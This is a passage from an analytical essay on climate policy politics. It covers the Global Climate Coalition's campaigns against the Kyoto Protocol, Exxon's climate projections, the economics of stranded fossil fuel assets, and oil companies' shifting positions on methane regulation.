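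In *The 1995 IPCC Report*, Edwards and Schneider (1997) examined whether Santer had broken the rules. Schneider was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on the assessment and signed a letter defending Santer. They found that the IPCC's written rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter's acceptance, so the GCC's reading was not completely implausible. But the rules did require authors to respond to reviewers, and a co-chairman of the working group had authorized the changes. The US government had asked that the authors revise their text after Madrid, and none of the 96 countries represented there supported the complaint. An editorial in *Nature* called the GCC's analysis generally false, but allowed that the edits may have subtly favored the report's conclusions.

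Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges, but the attack didn't change what governments did. On July 17, five weeks after Seitz's article, the United States announced at a climate conference in Geneva that it would support a binding emissions target. Its representative, Tim Wirth, quoted the IPCC report at length and called the science convincing.

### Cost studies and advertising

The GCC also argued that emission limits would be too expensive, a claim that did not depend on the science. In July 1989, a month after its founding, it released a commissioned study of a proposal in Congress to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2000. The study predicted that power costs would rise by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. In June 1998, while fighting ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, the GCC circulated an estimate by the consultancy WEFA that the treaty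 would cost a family of four $2,700. That August, a trade paper cited a GCC-sponsored study that put the economic damage at up to $120 billion, compared with a White House estimate of $7–12 billion.

The White House also had a stake in its estimate, because it was trying to win support for the treaty. The bigger problem is that the GCC's studies did not fully examine the costs of failing to act. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of them, later said that he and his colleagues had intentionally neglected to do so. If a family pays $2,700 to avoid $3,000 of damage, it comes out $300 ahead, but a study that counts only the payment will report a loss of $2,700.

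By 1995 the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) had decided to put economic costs at the center of its publicity. That April, governments meeting in Berlin had agreed, with the Clinton administration's support, to negotiate binding limits for developed countries. The GCC's *Communications Program* (1995) predicted that direct appeals to the administration would change the American position only "at the margin", so the coalition decided to work through Congress instead. It also expected economic consequences to attract more attention than statements about scientific uncertainty, especially if people on "Main Street" could see what was at stake for them.

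The plan was to concentrate on no more than ten regions that mattered to key members of Congress. The GCC and its public relations firm, E. Bruce Harrison, would recruit local business leaders to sign opinion articles, meet newspaper editors and speak to civic clubs. They would also look for a "highly credible" economist willing to sign articles. Members of Congress would then hear about lost jobs and higher energy bills from their own constituents, with no obvious connection to a Washington lobby. The planners kept scientific uncertainty as one of their three themes, alongside the economy and the loss of national sovereignty to the United Nations.

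In September 1997, three months before the Kyoto conference, a separate body set up by the GCC and several trade associations, the Global Climate Information Project, started a $13 million advertising campaign. That is more than the GCC itself is known to have ever spent. The advertisements warned of higher gasoline prices, and their slogan, "It's not global and it won't work", referred to the lack of limits on developing countries. O'Keefe thought the campaign had been very successful in turning the public against the treaty, but the United States still signed it.

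### Lobbying and the Byrd–Hagel vote

The GCC argued for voluntary measures and new technology in the talks that led to the first climate treaty, the 1992 United Nations climate convention. The administration of George H. W. Bush also opposed binding cuts, and the final text contained none. The GCC then urged the Senate to approve the convention, and the Senate did so by voice vote. President Clinton's 1993 national climate plan relied entirely on voluntary measures, and the GCC told NAM that it had played a "pivotal role" in that outcome.

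After the setback in Berlin, the GCC stepped up its presence at the talks. According to the Climate Investigations Center, the GCC had 28 registered delegates at the Geneva conference in July 1996, and another 17 people from its member companies attended under the names of eight other organizations. The center also counts at least ten meetings between the GCC and senior American officials in 1996 and 1997.

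The administration still supported binding limits, but a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. O'Keefe recalled that the GCC met members of Congress every week. It worked with Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, to gather support for a resolution on the coming treaty. The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95 to 0 in July 1997. Under the resolution, the United States should sign an agreement only if developing countries also committed to limiting their emissions and the agreement would not seriously harm the American economy.

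The resolution did not bind President Clinton, and his negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December. But the protocol set no numerical limits for developing countries, so it failed the resolution's first condition. The American negotiators tried to bring those countries in at a conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998 but failed. The United States signed the protocol that month, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

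The GCC had meanwhile tried to raise money for another campaign. Most of its members thought the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate were enough protection, and a former GCC official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there". Olson's formula predicts this, because once a treaty is very unlikely to pass, further lobbying against it is worth little, even to a company that would lose a great deal if it passed.

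### The oil industry's own campaign

According to Brulle, oil companies working alongside the GCC also tried to undermine climate science internationally through the International Petroleum Industry Environmental Conservation Association (IPIECA), in an effort led by Exxon.

In April 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan. The group included staff from Exxon, Chevron and Southern Company and members of conservative think tanks. They wanted ordinary citizens and journalists to see climate science as uncertain, which would make the Kyoto Protocol harder to ratify in the United States. They proposed to recruit scientists who were not already well known in the debate and train them to deal with the press. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later reprinted the plan. Because it was a draft proposal, it is better evidence of what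 the group intended than of what it did.

Exxon had been studying the subject for two decades by then. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff, and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five papers. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

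Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error, and 12 did when the team allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual ones. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test and on whether several scenarios from one graph are counted separately. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

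The study also gives each projection a skill score, from 100 percent for a perfect forecast to zero for one no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent for the rate of warming, while the three projections Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

The company's leaders spoke about such models very differently in public. In 1999 Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Exxon Mobil dismissed its own researchers' climate predictions*. Supran also told the Senate Budget Committee that a 1989 internal Exxon memo advised the company to put more public emphasis on costs and "political realities".

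ExxonMobil denies the charge of deception. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers available to the public. People who talk about what "Exxon knew", he said, "are wrong in their conclusions".

Spitler is right that Exxon had no secret science. Supran and colleagues themselves found its projections to be about as good as those of universities and governments, and some of them appeared in journals. Nor could anyone in the 1980s have known how accurate the projections would prove to be. But in 1985 the Exxon scientist in charge of the modeling described it inside the company as "state of the art", and Spitler's answer does not explain why Raymond later spoke of speculation. (Two of the study's three authors have given expert advice in lawsuits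 against oil companies, though readers can check their figures against published temperature records.)

### How much difference the GCC made

Most of the people who boasted of the GCC's success had a reason to exaggerate it. Harrison's firm claimed, in promotional material meant to attract clients, that it had "turned the tide" of press coverage and influenced Clinton's choice of voluntary measures. The GCC made its claims in reports to NAM, which had founded and financially supported it.

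The best-known acknowledgment of the GCC's influence came from the State Department. In June 2001, three months after President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, department staff prepared talking points for a meeting between Under Secretary Paula Dobriansky and the GCC. One read "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". This is stronger evidence because it comes from the administration that made the decision. Still, officials often flatter the groups they meet, "in part" doesn't show how much the GCC's input mattered, and the Senate had already made ratification very unlikely in 1997.

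The GCC probably did not decide the Byrd–Hagel vote, though the vote is often considered its greatest victory. Lobbyists matter most when a vote is close, and even if the GCC had been responsible for 40 of the 95 votes, the resolution would still have passed by 55 to 40. The GCC's $13 million advertising campaign cannot have influenced the result, since it began two months later. The vote may also make the Senate look more hostile to a climate treaty than it was, because a senator who wanted one could support the resolution as advice to the negotiators.

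Many Americans had their own reasons to worry about competition from countries without limits. Labor unions feared for jobs in mining and manufacturing, and senators from industrial states could see that the Berlin agreement called for new cuts only from developed countries. Conservative think tanks were also campaigning. They opposed regulation on principle and would probably have fought a climate treaty even without the GCC. Brulle's *Denialism* (2020) dates the organized effort to discredit climate science to a 1989 report by one of these think tanks, the George C. Marshall Institute.

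The GCC may have influenced which objections people raised more than how senators voted. It told Congress in September 1990 that any agreement must include developing countries, almost seven years before Byrd and Hagel made that a condition. It pressed the same demand at the Rio conference in 1992, knowing, in Brulle's account, that developing countries would refuse. The GCC repeated this objection for years to the people who would eventually vote, although it was obvious enough that others would have thought of it.

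The GCC's success also depended heavily on what it was asking for. It failed to stop the Berlin agreement, discredit the IPCC or keep American negotiators from accepting the Kyoto Protocol. It did better when it only needed American politicians to leave things as they were. In the Senate, 34 votes are enough to block a treaty, and an industry with allies in both parties and every coal state could count on those votes without much persuasion.

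Brulle points out that the United States adopted no successful limits on carbon emissions while the GCC existed. But Congress also passed none in the decade after the GCC disbanded in 2002, which suggests that the opposition did not depend on this one organization. Brulle also shows that newer groups, such as the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, had taken up the GCC's methods by then.

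## Assets that cannot be put to other uses

The CFC makers and the members of the GCC could both organize against a treaty, but they stood to lose different things. A chemical company that stopped making CFCs could still use most of its expertise and some of its equipment, while an oil company has no other use for oil it has to leave in the ground. Their assets differ in what economists call asset specificity, which is how much value an asset loses when its owner moves it to its next best use.

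### What a rule costs the owner

A rule costs an asset's owner the difference between what the asset would be worth without the rule and what it is worth under the owner's best remaining option. The owner may be able to keep using the asset within the rule's limits, convert it to another purpose or sell it. Analysts use the term "stranded asset" for one whose value is destroyed by climate policy or cheaper clean technology before the end of its expected life.

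Suppose a power plant will earn $100 million a year for 30 years. Later earnings are worth less today because money received sooner can be invested. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the first year's $100 million is worth $92.6 million now, the last year's is worth just under $10 million, and all 30 years' earnings are worth about $1,126 million. If a rule closes the plant after 10 years and the site has no other use, the owner keeps earnings worth about $671 million and loses about $455 million.

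A campaign against the rule is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of avoiding closure, *L* is the loss from closure and *C* is the cost of the campaign. A $2 million campaign has to raise that chance by only a little more than about 0.44 percentage points, so the owner could be right to pay for a campaign that he expects to fail.

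Keeping the plant open for even one more year, an eleventh, is worth $43 million today, more than 20 times the cost of the campaign. This helps to explain why opponents of a rule often settle for a delay, as they did in the shipping talks.

The loss is smaller if the plant has another use. If the owner can convert it in year 10 for $300 million and then earn $80 million a year for the remaining 20 years, the loss falls to about $230 million, and the campaign has to be twice as effective to be worth its cost. The loss is also smaller if the plant is older. If it had only 12 years left to run, closing it after 10 would cost the owner $83 million.

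### Why a sale passes the opposition on

Selling the plant to another power company would not eliminate the loss, because the buyer would face the same rule. Once the rule has passed, the plant is worth only $671 million to either company, so the seller has already taken the loss. If a buyer who doesn't believe the rule is coming pays the full $1,126 million beforehand, the buyer takes the loss instead.

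If everyone thinks the rule has an even chance of passing, a buyer would pay about $898 million for the plant, halfway between its values with and without the rule. The buyer would then lose $227 million if the rule passed and gain the same amount if it failed. The plant is still worth $455 million more without the rule, so the new owner has as much reason to lobby as the old one had.

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) points out that selling a coal mine changes its owner but still leaves somebody with an interest in the mine. Fossil fuel plants are sold on a large scale. *Private Equity Ownership of U.S. Power Plants* (2022), by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, counted almost 700 American power plants, most of them burning fossil fuels, that belonged to private equity firms or their affiliates in 2020 and 2021.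 An investment fund may have less influence over a state legislature than a local utility with thousands of employees. A sale can therefore weaken opposition to climate policy, but it doesn't remove the reason for that opposition unless the buyer wants the site for something else.

### CFC plants and oil fields

CFC producers could adapt their assets fairly easily. They could make HCFC-22 with much the same equipment as CFC-12, because both are made by reacting hydrogen fluoride with a chlorinated compound. Other substitutes needed new plants, but the companies already knew how to handle fluorine, test chemicals for toxicity and work with refrigerator makers. That knowledge became more valuable once governments limited CFCs.

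Oil and coal reserves are much harder to put to other uses. Their value comes from selling what is in the ground, and most customers burn it. Plastics and other uses that release less carbon dioxide would support a smaller market. Pipelines are fixed in place, and converting one to carry hydrogen or carbon dioxide makes sense only with a supplier at one end and a customer at the other. Refineries are more flexible. Companies have converted some to make fuel from vegetable oil and waste fat, though often with lower output.

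Colgan and colleagues put oil companies at the extreme end of their scale, among owners with very high exit costs. They write that the companies' reserves, drilling technology and refineries can earn money only from fossil fuels. That is true of the reserves but too strong a claim about the rest. Engineers who build offshore platforms know how to anchor large structures in rough seas, which is useful for offshore wind farms. Drillers can work on geothermal wells, and petrochemical businesses can sell to manufacturers. Geologists who look for oil can look for places to store carbon dioxide, which Norway's state oil company has been injecting under the North Sea since 1996.

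Fossil fuel companies can use some of their skills in renewable energy, but this does not preserve the value of their reserves, and the new business may be less profitable. Jessica Green notes in *It’s Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* that renewable projects have high initial costs and thin margins. She also points out that renewables are still a tiny part of the energy that oil and gas companies produce.

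Carbon storage instead raises the value of continued use, because it lets a company keep selling fuel. A company that is good at storage therefore has reason to accept an emissions limit that gives credit for stored carbon, while still opposing a limit on extraction.

Asset specificity also depends on what else the owner has. CFCs were such a small part of Hoechst's sales that even a complete ban would barely have affected the company. Norway has reduced its dependence on oil by putting the proceeds into a sovereign wealth fund, which can invest in almost anything. Saudi Arabia would find it much harder to leave the oil business without a large loss.

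### When a conflict becomes one over survival

Colgan and colleagues use these differences to build a general theory of climate politics, based on two kinds of asset. "Climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, lose value when governments restrict emissions. "Climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal houses and fisheries, lose value as the planet warms. Most owners have some of each, and the policies they want depend on the mix and on how cheaply they can change it.

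In this theory, policy changes the value of assets, which in turn changes how much political power their owners have. Owners of valuable assets can pay for lobbying, and governments hesitate to damage a large industry even when nobody lobbies. A climate policy that lasts long enough makes fossil fuel owners poorer and so weakens opposition to the next policy, but if the owners block it, they stay rich enough to block the next one too.

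One explanation for why climate treaties fail is that some countries try to stop others from cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia has done this because those cuts would reduce demand for its oil. This differs from free-riding between countries, which many scholars have blamed, because a free rider would be happy to see everyone else cut emissions. The votes on the shipping framework fit obstruction better than free-riding.

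Ordinary politics is about who gets how much, but Colgan and colleagues call a conflict "existential" when someone could completely lose something of central importance. A tax that took a tenth of an oil company's profits would hurt the company, but it would survive. Hoechst could have lost its entire CFC business, but that business was not important enough for its loss to threaten the company.

The Polish town of Bełchatów meets both conditions. Its power plants supply about 20 percent of the country's electricity. The company that runs the plants and the coal mine employs 8,000 people, and the rest of the town's 60,000 residents depend on it indirectly. The town venerates St. Barbara, the patron saint of miners, and its logo is an "on" button. Colgan and colleagues expect people in such places to defend coal by appealing to patriotism and identity as well as jobs, so compensating the mine's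 owner would not settle the conflict.

In *Existential politics*, Green (2025) develops the theory into a criticism of climate diplomacy. She told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that governments had spent decades "managing tons", meaning they measured and traded emissions while leaving the owners of fossil assets as powerful as before. She adds the owners of clean energy assets as a third group. She wants governments to strengthen this group, and wants to weaken fossil fuel owners through international tax, trade and investment rules.

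Green's essay criticizes the arbitration system that lets foreign investors sue a government whose policies reduce the value of their investments. According to the essay, the average award to a fossil fuel company is $600 million, five times the average for other companies. The Australian mining magnate Clive Palmer sought about $400 billion from his own government after it refused him mining licenses. He had moved assets to a company in Singapore so that he could sue as a foreign investor. He lost in September 2025.

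Ending these protections would make new fossil fuel projects riskier, as Green intends, but it would also give existing owners more to fight for. Closure would cost the power plant's owner $455 million without compensation, but only $155 million if the owner expects to receive $300 million (in today's money). Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, and Colgan and colleagues suggest that governments may need to compensate owners in ways other voters will accept, such as taking over the pension debts of dying coal companies. Paying owners and weakening them can both reduce opposition, but the two approaches work against each other to some extent.

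### How much value is at risk, and who owns it

Estimates of stranded assets run from less than $0.2 trillion to more than $30 trillion, mainly because they cover different things. The highest come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT News reports that fuel left in the ground through 2050 would be worth $21.5 trillion if countries kept to their existing Paris pledges and $30.6 trillion if the world reached net zero in 2050. Both figures are relative to a world with no climate policy. Few investors are likely to still expect such a world, so these totals are a poor guide to what they think they could lose.

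In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) estimated the profits that investors initially expected from oil and gas production, then subtracted what would remain if expected demand fell. The difference was more than $1 trillion in present value. Corporate Knights' *A trillion reasons to transition off fossil fuels* gives the figure as $1.4 trillion. Professional Pensions reports a broader estimate, by the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association and the analysts Transition Risk Exeter, of $2.28 trillion at risk by 2040 across oil, gas, coal and related infrastructure.

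Power plants add to these totals. Von Dulong (2023), in *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets*, compared the world's fossil fuel plants with the capacity that the International Energy Agency considered compatible with 2°C of warming. She assumed that the oldest plants in each region would close first and counted the construction costs that owners would not have recovered by then. Between 2021 and 2050, plants totaling almost 2.8 million megawatts would have to close early, leaving more than $500 billion of these costs unrecovered. This figure leaves out lost profits, which could make it much higher, she told Global Trade Review (*Pursuing warming target could strand US$500bn in power sector assets*).

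A newer study, by Robert Fofrich Navarro and colleagues in *Nature Sustainability*, instead estimated how carbon prices would affect the income of 16,438 generators. Tocco's *A $770 Billion Climate Cost Lands on just 25 Power Companies* (2026) summarizes the results. Holding warming to 1.5°C would add about $18.9 trillion to operators' costs. The researchers assumed that companies could pass 90 percent of this on to customers, which left about $1.9 trillion in stranded assets. That assumption is uncertain, and small changes to it have a large effect on the result. The loss would be $0.9 trillion if companies could pass on 95 percent, and about three times as much, $2.8 trillion, if they could pass on 85 percent.

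The loss depends just as much on the temperature target. With the same 90 percent assumption, it falls to $0.5 trillion at 2°C and $0.16 trillion at 2.6°C. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) puts the world on course for about 2.5°C, so owners who expect current trends to continue have fairly little to fear. But their reason to lobby depends on what a stricter policy would cost them. By von Dulong's figures, the pledges governments had already announced would strand power plants worth $212 billion, so owners would save almost $300 billion by keeping governments from going further.

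The losses are concentrated, especially in electricity. In the 1.5°C scenario, 25 companies hold more than $770 billion of the $1.9 trillion, an average of about $31 billion each. Many of the largest are state-owned companies in China and India, where coal plants are on average less than 15 years old and have decades of expected income left. Von Dulong traced ownership further up and found the governments of China, India, South Korea and Indonesia at the top. In India, one company, NTPC, accounts for most of the country's potential losses, while American losses are spread much more evenly across companies.

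Oil and gas losses fall mostly on private investors in rich countries, according to Semieniuk and colleagues. Corporate Knights concludes from this that investors have a powerful interest in moving away from fossil fuels. They do if they can still sell at a good price, but someone else must then buy the assets. Investors who cannot sell without a loss have an interest in keeping the wells running.

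All these estimates depend on the profits owners expect, which can change quickly. At the start of 2026, oil cost less than $70 a barrel and analysts expected a growing surplus. Then war involving Iran disrupted supplies, and by the fall the price was often above $100. *Stranded Assets, Princely Profits* (Semieniuk 2026) describes how expectations of scarcity pushed up the value of oil and gas companies. The same rule would now cost their owners more. If the power plant in the example earned $150 million a year instead of $100 million, closing it after 10 years would cost $682 million rather than $455 million.

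According to the campaign group Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026), existing extraction projects would produce nearly seven times the emissions that the 1.5°C target still allows. To meet the target, companies would have to leave about 85 percent of that carbon in the ground unless they captured it. Some people doubt that serious stranding will ever happen. A *Taipei Times* column noted in February 2026 that demand for coal, oil and gas was at a record high, although fear of stranding had led investors to sell their shares in oil and gas companies. High demand shows that governments have not imposed strict limits, but it increases the potential loss if they do.

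### Does exposure predict opposition?

It is easier to measure who would lose money than to show that they lobby harder. Von Dulong, for example, maps where resistance seems likely but does not test whether the most exposed owners resist more.

American electricity companies provide a more direct comparison. In states such as California and Massachusetts, reforms left investor-owned utilities without fossil fuel power plants to protect, and they now mainly deliver electricity that others generate. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* reviews research by Basseches, who found that these states could neutralize the utilities' opposition to broad emission cuts by rewarding them for saving energy.

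The same utilities often oppose net metering, which credits households with solar panels for the electricity they send to the grid. This also fits the theory, because these households buy less power from the utility, which still has to pay for its wires. But California and Massachusetts are also strongly Democratic, and the review finds that utilities are more likely to support climate policy in such states, so ownership is probably only part of the explanation.

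*A worldwide analysis of stranded fossil fuel assets' impact* found that power plants emitted more carbon dioxide in countries whose fossil fuel assets were at risk from climate policy. Owners may be trying to earn what they can before the rules tighten. But countries with large reserves could also have weaker rules or cheaper fuel, and burning more coal does not show that a company lobbied against climate policy.

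Companies with both fossil and clean assets are harder to predict. Among owners exposed to stranding, von Dulong found that those with more to lose also tended to own more nuclear and renewable capacity, with a correlation of 0.69. She suggests that these holdings could soften their resistance to climate policy. Part of the correlation may reflect company size, since larger companies tend to own more of both. Most owners in her data had either stranded assets or clean ones, but not both.

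Buying wind farms does not make a company close its coal plants. *Transition dynamics of electricity asset-owning firms* (2024) cites Alova, who studied more than 3,000 utilities and found that many had adopted renewables but most were maintaining or expanding their fossil fuel capacity. If a policy costs a company $455 million by closing its power plant but adds $200 million to the value of its wind farms, the company still loses $255 million. The company would do best to support subsidies for wind while opposing the closure.

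### The owners who did not mobilize

The theory's predictions have been least accurate for owners of threatened property. Colgan and colleagues expected these owners to demand emission cuts as the damage became visible. They pointed to a 2017 letter to the G20 governments in which investors with $22 trillion in assets supported the Paris Agreement.

Property owners in the Netherlands have not united behind stronger emission cuts, although the country should be a good place to find such a movement. Much of it is at risk of flooding, homeowners have large mortgages, and the central bank began testing the financial system for physical climate risks in 2017. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026), in *Housing and the politics of climate adaptation*, estimate that damage to Dutch housing could cost €36–91 billion by 2050. Owners instead argue over who should pay for protection, and an emerging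 coalition wants the government to cover the losses.

Olson's reasoning explains much of this. Dutch homeowners would share the benefit of lower emissions with everyone else on Earth, but if they persuade their own government to repair their foundations, they get the benefit themselves. An oil company, by contrast, can protect its assets by blocking a rule in one country. The damage to the Dutch houses is also still small compared with their value. Colgan and colleagues allowed that vulnerable owners might prefer adaptation or compensation to emission cuts.

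Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, argues that emissions take a decade or more to have their full effect and that energy systems also change slowly. These delays make the problem worse, because by the time coastal owners feel that their property is doomed, emission cuts can no longer save it. Paterson would replace these owners in the theory with the owners of clean energy assets, who gain from climate policy as soon as it takes effect.

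He also objects that material interests cannot explain everything. British mining communities are still nostalgic for coal, but people from those communities often oppose new mines. Colgan and colleagues accept that institutions and culture affect how people see their interests. They treat assets as a first approximation and name Norway as an exception, because it supports climate policy more than its oil wealth would suggest. Assets also do not easily explain why conservative think tanks fought the Kyoto Protocol, since they owned no oil fields.

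Asset specificity explains how hard an industry will fight better than it explains when the industry will stop. When DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, it had much the same plants and expertise as five years earlier.

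## How the threat of regulation changes a company's position

By 1986, DuPont had become more likely to face strict rules on CFCs. The threat of regulation can change what a company says even if its assets stay the same. Distinguishing between the company's interest, its preferences and its position helps explain how.

A company's interest is whatever makes it more profitable, given its assets, products and rivals. Its preferences are its ranking of the available policies, and its position is the support or opposition it expresses. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, use these definitions to distinguish sincere support, where the rule serves the company's commercial interest, from strategic support, where the company would rather not have the rule but expects something worse without it.

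Suppose a mild rule would cost a company $20 million and a strict one $100 million. If the company fights both, there is a 60 percent chance that the government imposes the strict rule and a 40 percent chance that it does nothing, so fighting has an expected cost of $60 million. Endorsing the mild rule costs only $20 million if that settles the matter, so the company endorses a rule it doesn't want. Then an election cuts the chance of the strict rule to 10 percent. Fighting now has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company does better to withdraw its endorsement, even though its interest and preferences haven't changed.

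A company lowers its expected cost by endorsing the mild rule when *q* × *S* is greater than *M*, where *q* is the chance of the strict rule if the company fights, *S* is the cost of the strict rule and *M* is the cost of the mild one. In the example, the break-even value of *q* is 20 percent.

### Four positions

In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) sorted companies by whether a rule would help or hurt them and by how much regulatory pressure they felt. He applied this scheme to the creation of the European Union's market in emission permits. He called it "hedging" when a company under pressure backed a rule that would hurt it. Vormedal and Meckling renamed hedging "strategic support" and widened the definition of regulatory pressure to include the whole political setting, such as public opinion and other interest groups.

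| | The political setting is against reform | The political setting favors reform |
|---|---|---|
| **The company would lose from the reform** | Opposition | Strategic support |
| **The company would gain from the reform** | Non-participation | Sincere support |

Non-participation is the least obvious of the four. A company that would gain from a reform may still stay out of the debate if the reform is unlikely to pass and speaking up would make enemies.

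### Politics, policy and markets

Vormedal and Meckling argue that a threat of regulation, an activist campaign or a shift among other companies usually produces only strategic support from a company, because these political changes do not change its interests. In the mid-1990s, for example, European food retailers began to support limits on imports of genetically modified food because they feared losing their customers' trust.

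Companies in the United States faced all three pressures before the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009. The bill would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases, and the agency was ready to do so if Congress did not act. Environmental groups had recruited some chief executives, and others followed. Jim Rogers, who ran the electricity company Duke Energy, said that when a parade forms you can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours".

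Duke, American Electric Power (AEP) and Exelon all supported cap and trade, but only Exelon's support was clearly sincere. Duke generated nearly 70 percent of its electricity from coal and AEP 84 percent, and both insisted on free permits that would cover most of their costs. Exelon generated more than 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants and expected a net gain from the cap-and-trade bill equal to 36 percent of its operating income. The bill later failed in the Senate.

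Changes in policy or markets can make a company's support for regulation sincere by altering what it gains or loses. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 set looser sulfur dioxide limits for existing power plants than for new ones. This protected the owners of old coal plants from new competitors, so they came to favor the law. A market change had a similar effect in England, where owners of large textile mills that had switched to steam power supported the Factory Act of 1833. The act restricted child labor, which smaller water-powered mills depended on more.

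Strategic support for regulation is less durable. General Motors' cars were among the least efficient on the market, so weaker fuel economy rules suited it better. In 2011 it nevertheless backed the Obama administration's plan to raise the average fuel economy of new cars to 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. The government had recently rescued the company, and California was threatening stricter rules of its own. In 2019 General Motors sided with the Trump administration, which wanted to relax the target, and it switched back soon after Trump lost the 2020 election.

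AEP changed its position because the terms of regulation had become worse for it, not because the threat had faded. It had supported cap and trade, which offered it free permits, but it opposed the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's later attempt to limit power plant emissions, as "too much too soon". At the time, AEP still relied on coal for 70 percent of its power.

### How oil companies split over methane

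Methane, the main component of natural gas, leaks from wells and pipelines. In the short term it is a much more powerful greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. A limit on leaks costs an oil company far less than a limit on extraction, because the company can keep producing and can sell some of the gas it saves.

*Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) traces the American industry's position on one federal methane rule from 2014 to 2021. The Obama administration adopted the rule for new wells and equipment in 2016, the first Trump administration removed it, and the Biden administration restored it. This allows a comparison of how the same companies responded to the same policy under three presidents, although the cost of controlling leaks was also falling.

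The study draws on 71 confidential interviews, 28 of them with people from oil and gas companies or their trade associations. The others were with investors, campaigners, officials, scientists and other experts. Drahos also used thousands of pages of internal documents from the American Petroleum Institute (API), ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell, which a congressional inquiry had released.

Under Obama, the industry's trade associations and more than 30 individual companies opposed the rule or asked for a weaker one. One reason was that the rule for new wells would oblige the EPA to regulate existing wells too, at much greater cost. Executives also feared that any sign of support would encourage stricter regulation, which Drahos calls "precipitation risk". If endorsing the mild rule in the earlier example still leaves a 30 percent chance of the strict one, the expected cost of endorsement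 rises from $20 million to $44 million. The company should then fight unless the chance of getting the strict rule if it fights is above 44 percent.

A few companies privately favored a federal rule, but none said so publicly. Those that disagreed with the industry position, even on particular provisions, risked calls from other chief executives or exclusion from trade association discussions. One executive recalled, "we also wanted to be a team player". Companies need their peers' help on many other issues. If a methane rule is worth $5 million to a company, but breaking ranks would cost it $10 million in lost influence over taxes and drilling permits, it does better to go along with the opposition.

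Drahos calls this "strategic opposition". Vormedal and Meckling would expect such a company to neither support nor oppose the rule, but a company that stays silent is still opposing it if its trade association does so on its behalf.

Twelve companies publicly endorsed federal methane regulation during Trump's first term, even though the threat of such regulation receded after he took office in 2017 and a company whose support depended on that threat had no reason to speak up. ExxonMobil was first, followed by BP, Shell and Norway's Equinor. Total, ConocoPhillips and several smaller producers and pipeline companies also broke ranks. One executive said that the dispute "almost broke up API".

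By then, leak detection had become cheaper, and many large companies had already started repairing leaks. They also worried about the reputation of natural gas, which they were selling as a cleaner alternative to coal. A 2018 study had found that methane emissions from the US oil and gas supply chain were about 60 percent higher than the EPA estimated. BP argued that voluntary action by a few companies could not solve the problem. A federal rule would make the large companies' competitors fix leaks too. Some smaller producers suspected that the large companies wanted to drive them out of business, which the companies supporting the rule denied.

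### The part played by investors

Investors added to the pressure. In late 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets signed a letter to oil and gas companies in support of methane rules. In December 2018, 61 investors with $1.9 trillion asked companies to oppose the rollback, and by August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion had signed a similar appeal. These totals include all the assets the investors managed, not just their oil and gas holdings. One executive told Drahos that endorsing the rule sent a signal but did not move a lot of capital.

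The investors focused on large listed companies and had much less contact with small producers and those owned by private equity firms. Most of the industry backed the rollback.

Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, found almost the opposite pattern in climate policy generally. They used campaign donations from 2012 to 2020 to measure how strongly American energy companies opposed it. Listed companies opposed it more than similar private ones did, and opposition was also stronger among companies that paid out more of their money to shareholders. Finnegan and Meckling argue that impatient investors want profits now, while the benefits of climate policy come later. Methane may be an exception because the repairs were cheap. A company can also endorse one rule to satisfy some of its investors while donating to politicians who oppose most of the others.

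Drahos counts a company's support for a rule as genuine if the company thinks the rule will improve its industry's reputation. Vormedal and Meckling would call much of this support strategic, because campaigners created the reputational problem. Drahos's approach better explains why the 12 companies spoke up when they did, but it makes it harder to distinguish wanting a rule from giving in to pressure. Some executives also expected harsher regulation later if leaks continued, so a more distant threat still mattered.

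When Biden took office in 2021, the methane rule looked almost certain to return. The API then endorsed federal methane regulation, partly to gain "a seat at the table". Four more companies and two other trade associations also declared support. Drahos interprets this broader shift as mainly strategic. Throughout the period, companies mostly argued about whether a federal rule should exist, so their statements did not show how strict a rule they would accept.

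### Methane rules from 2022 to 2026

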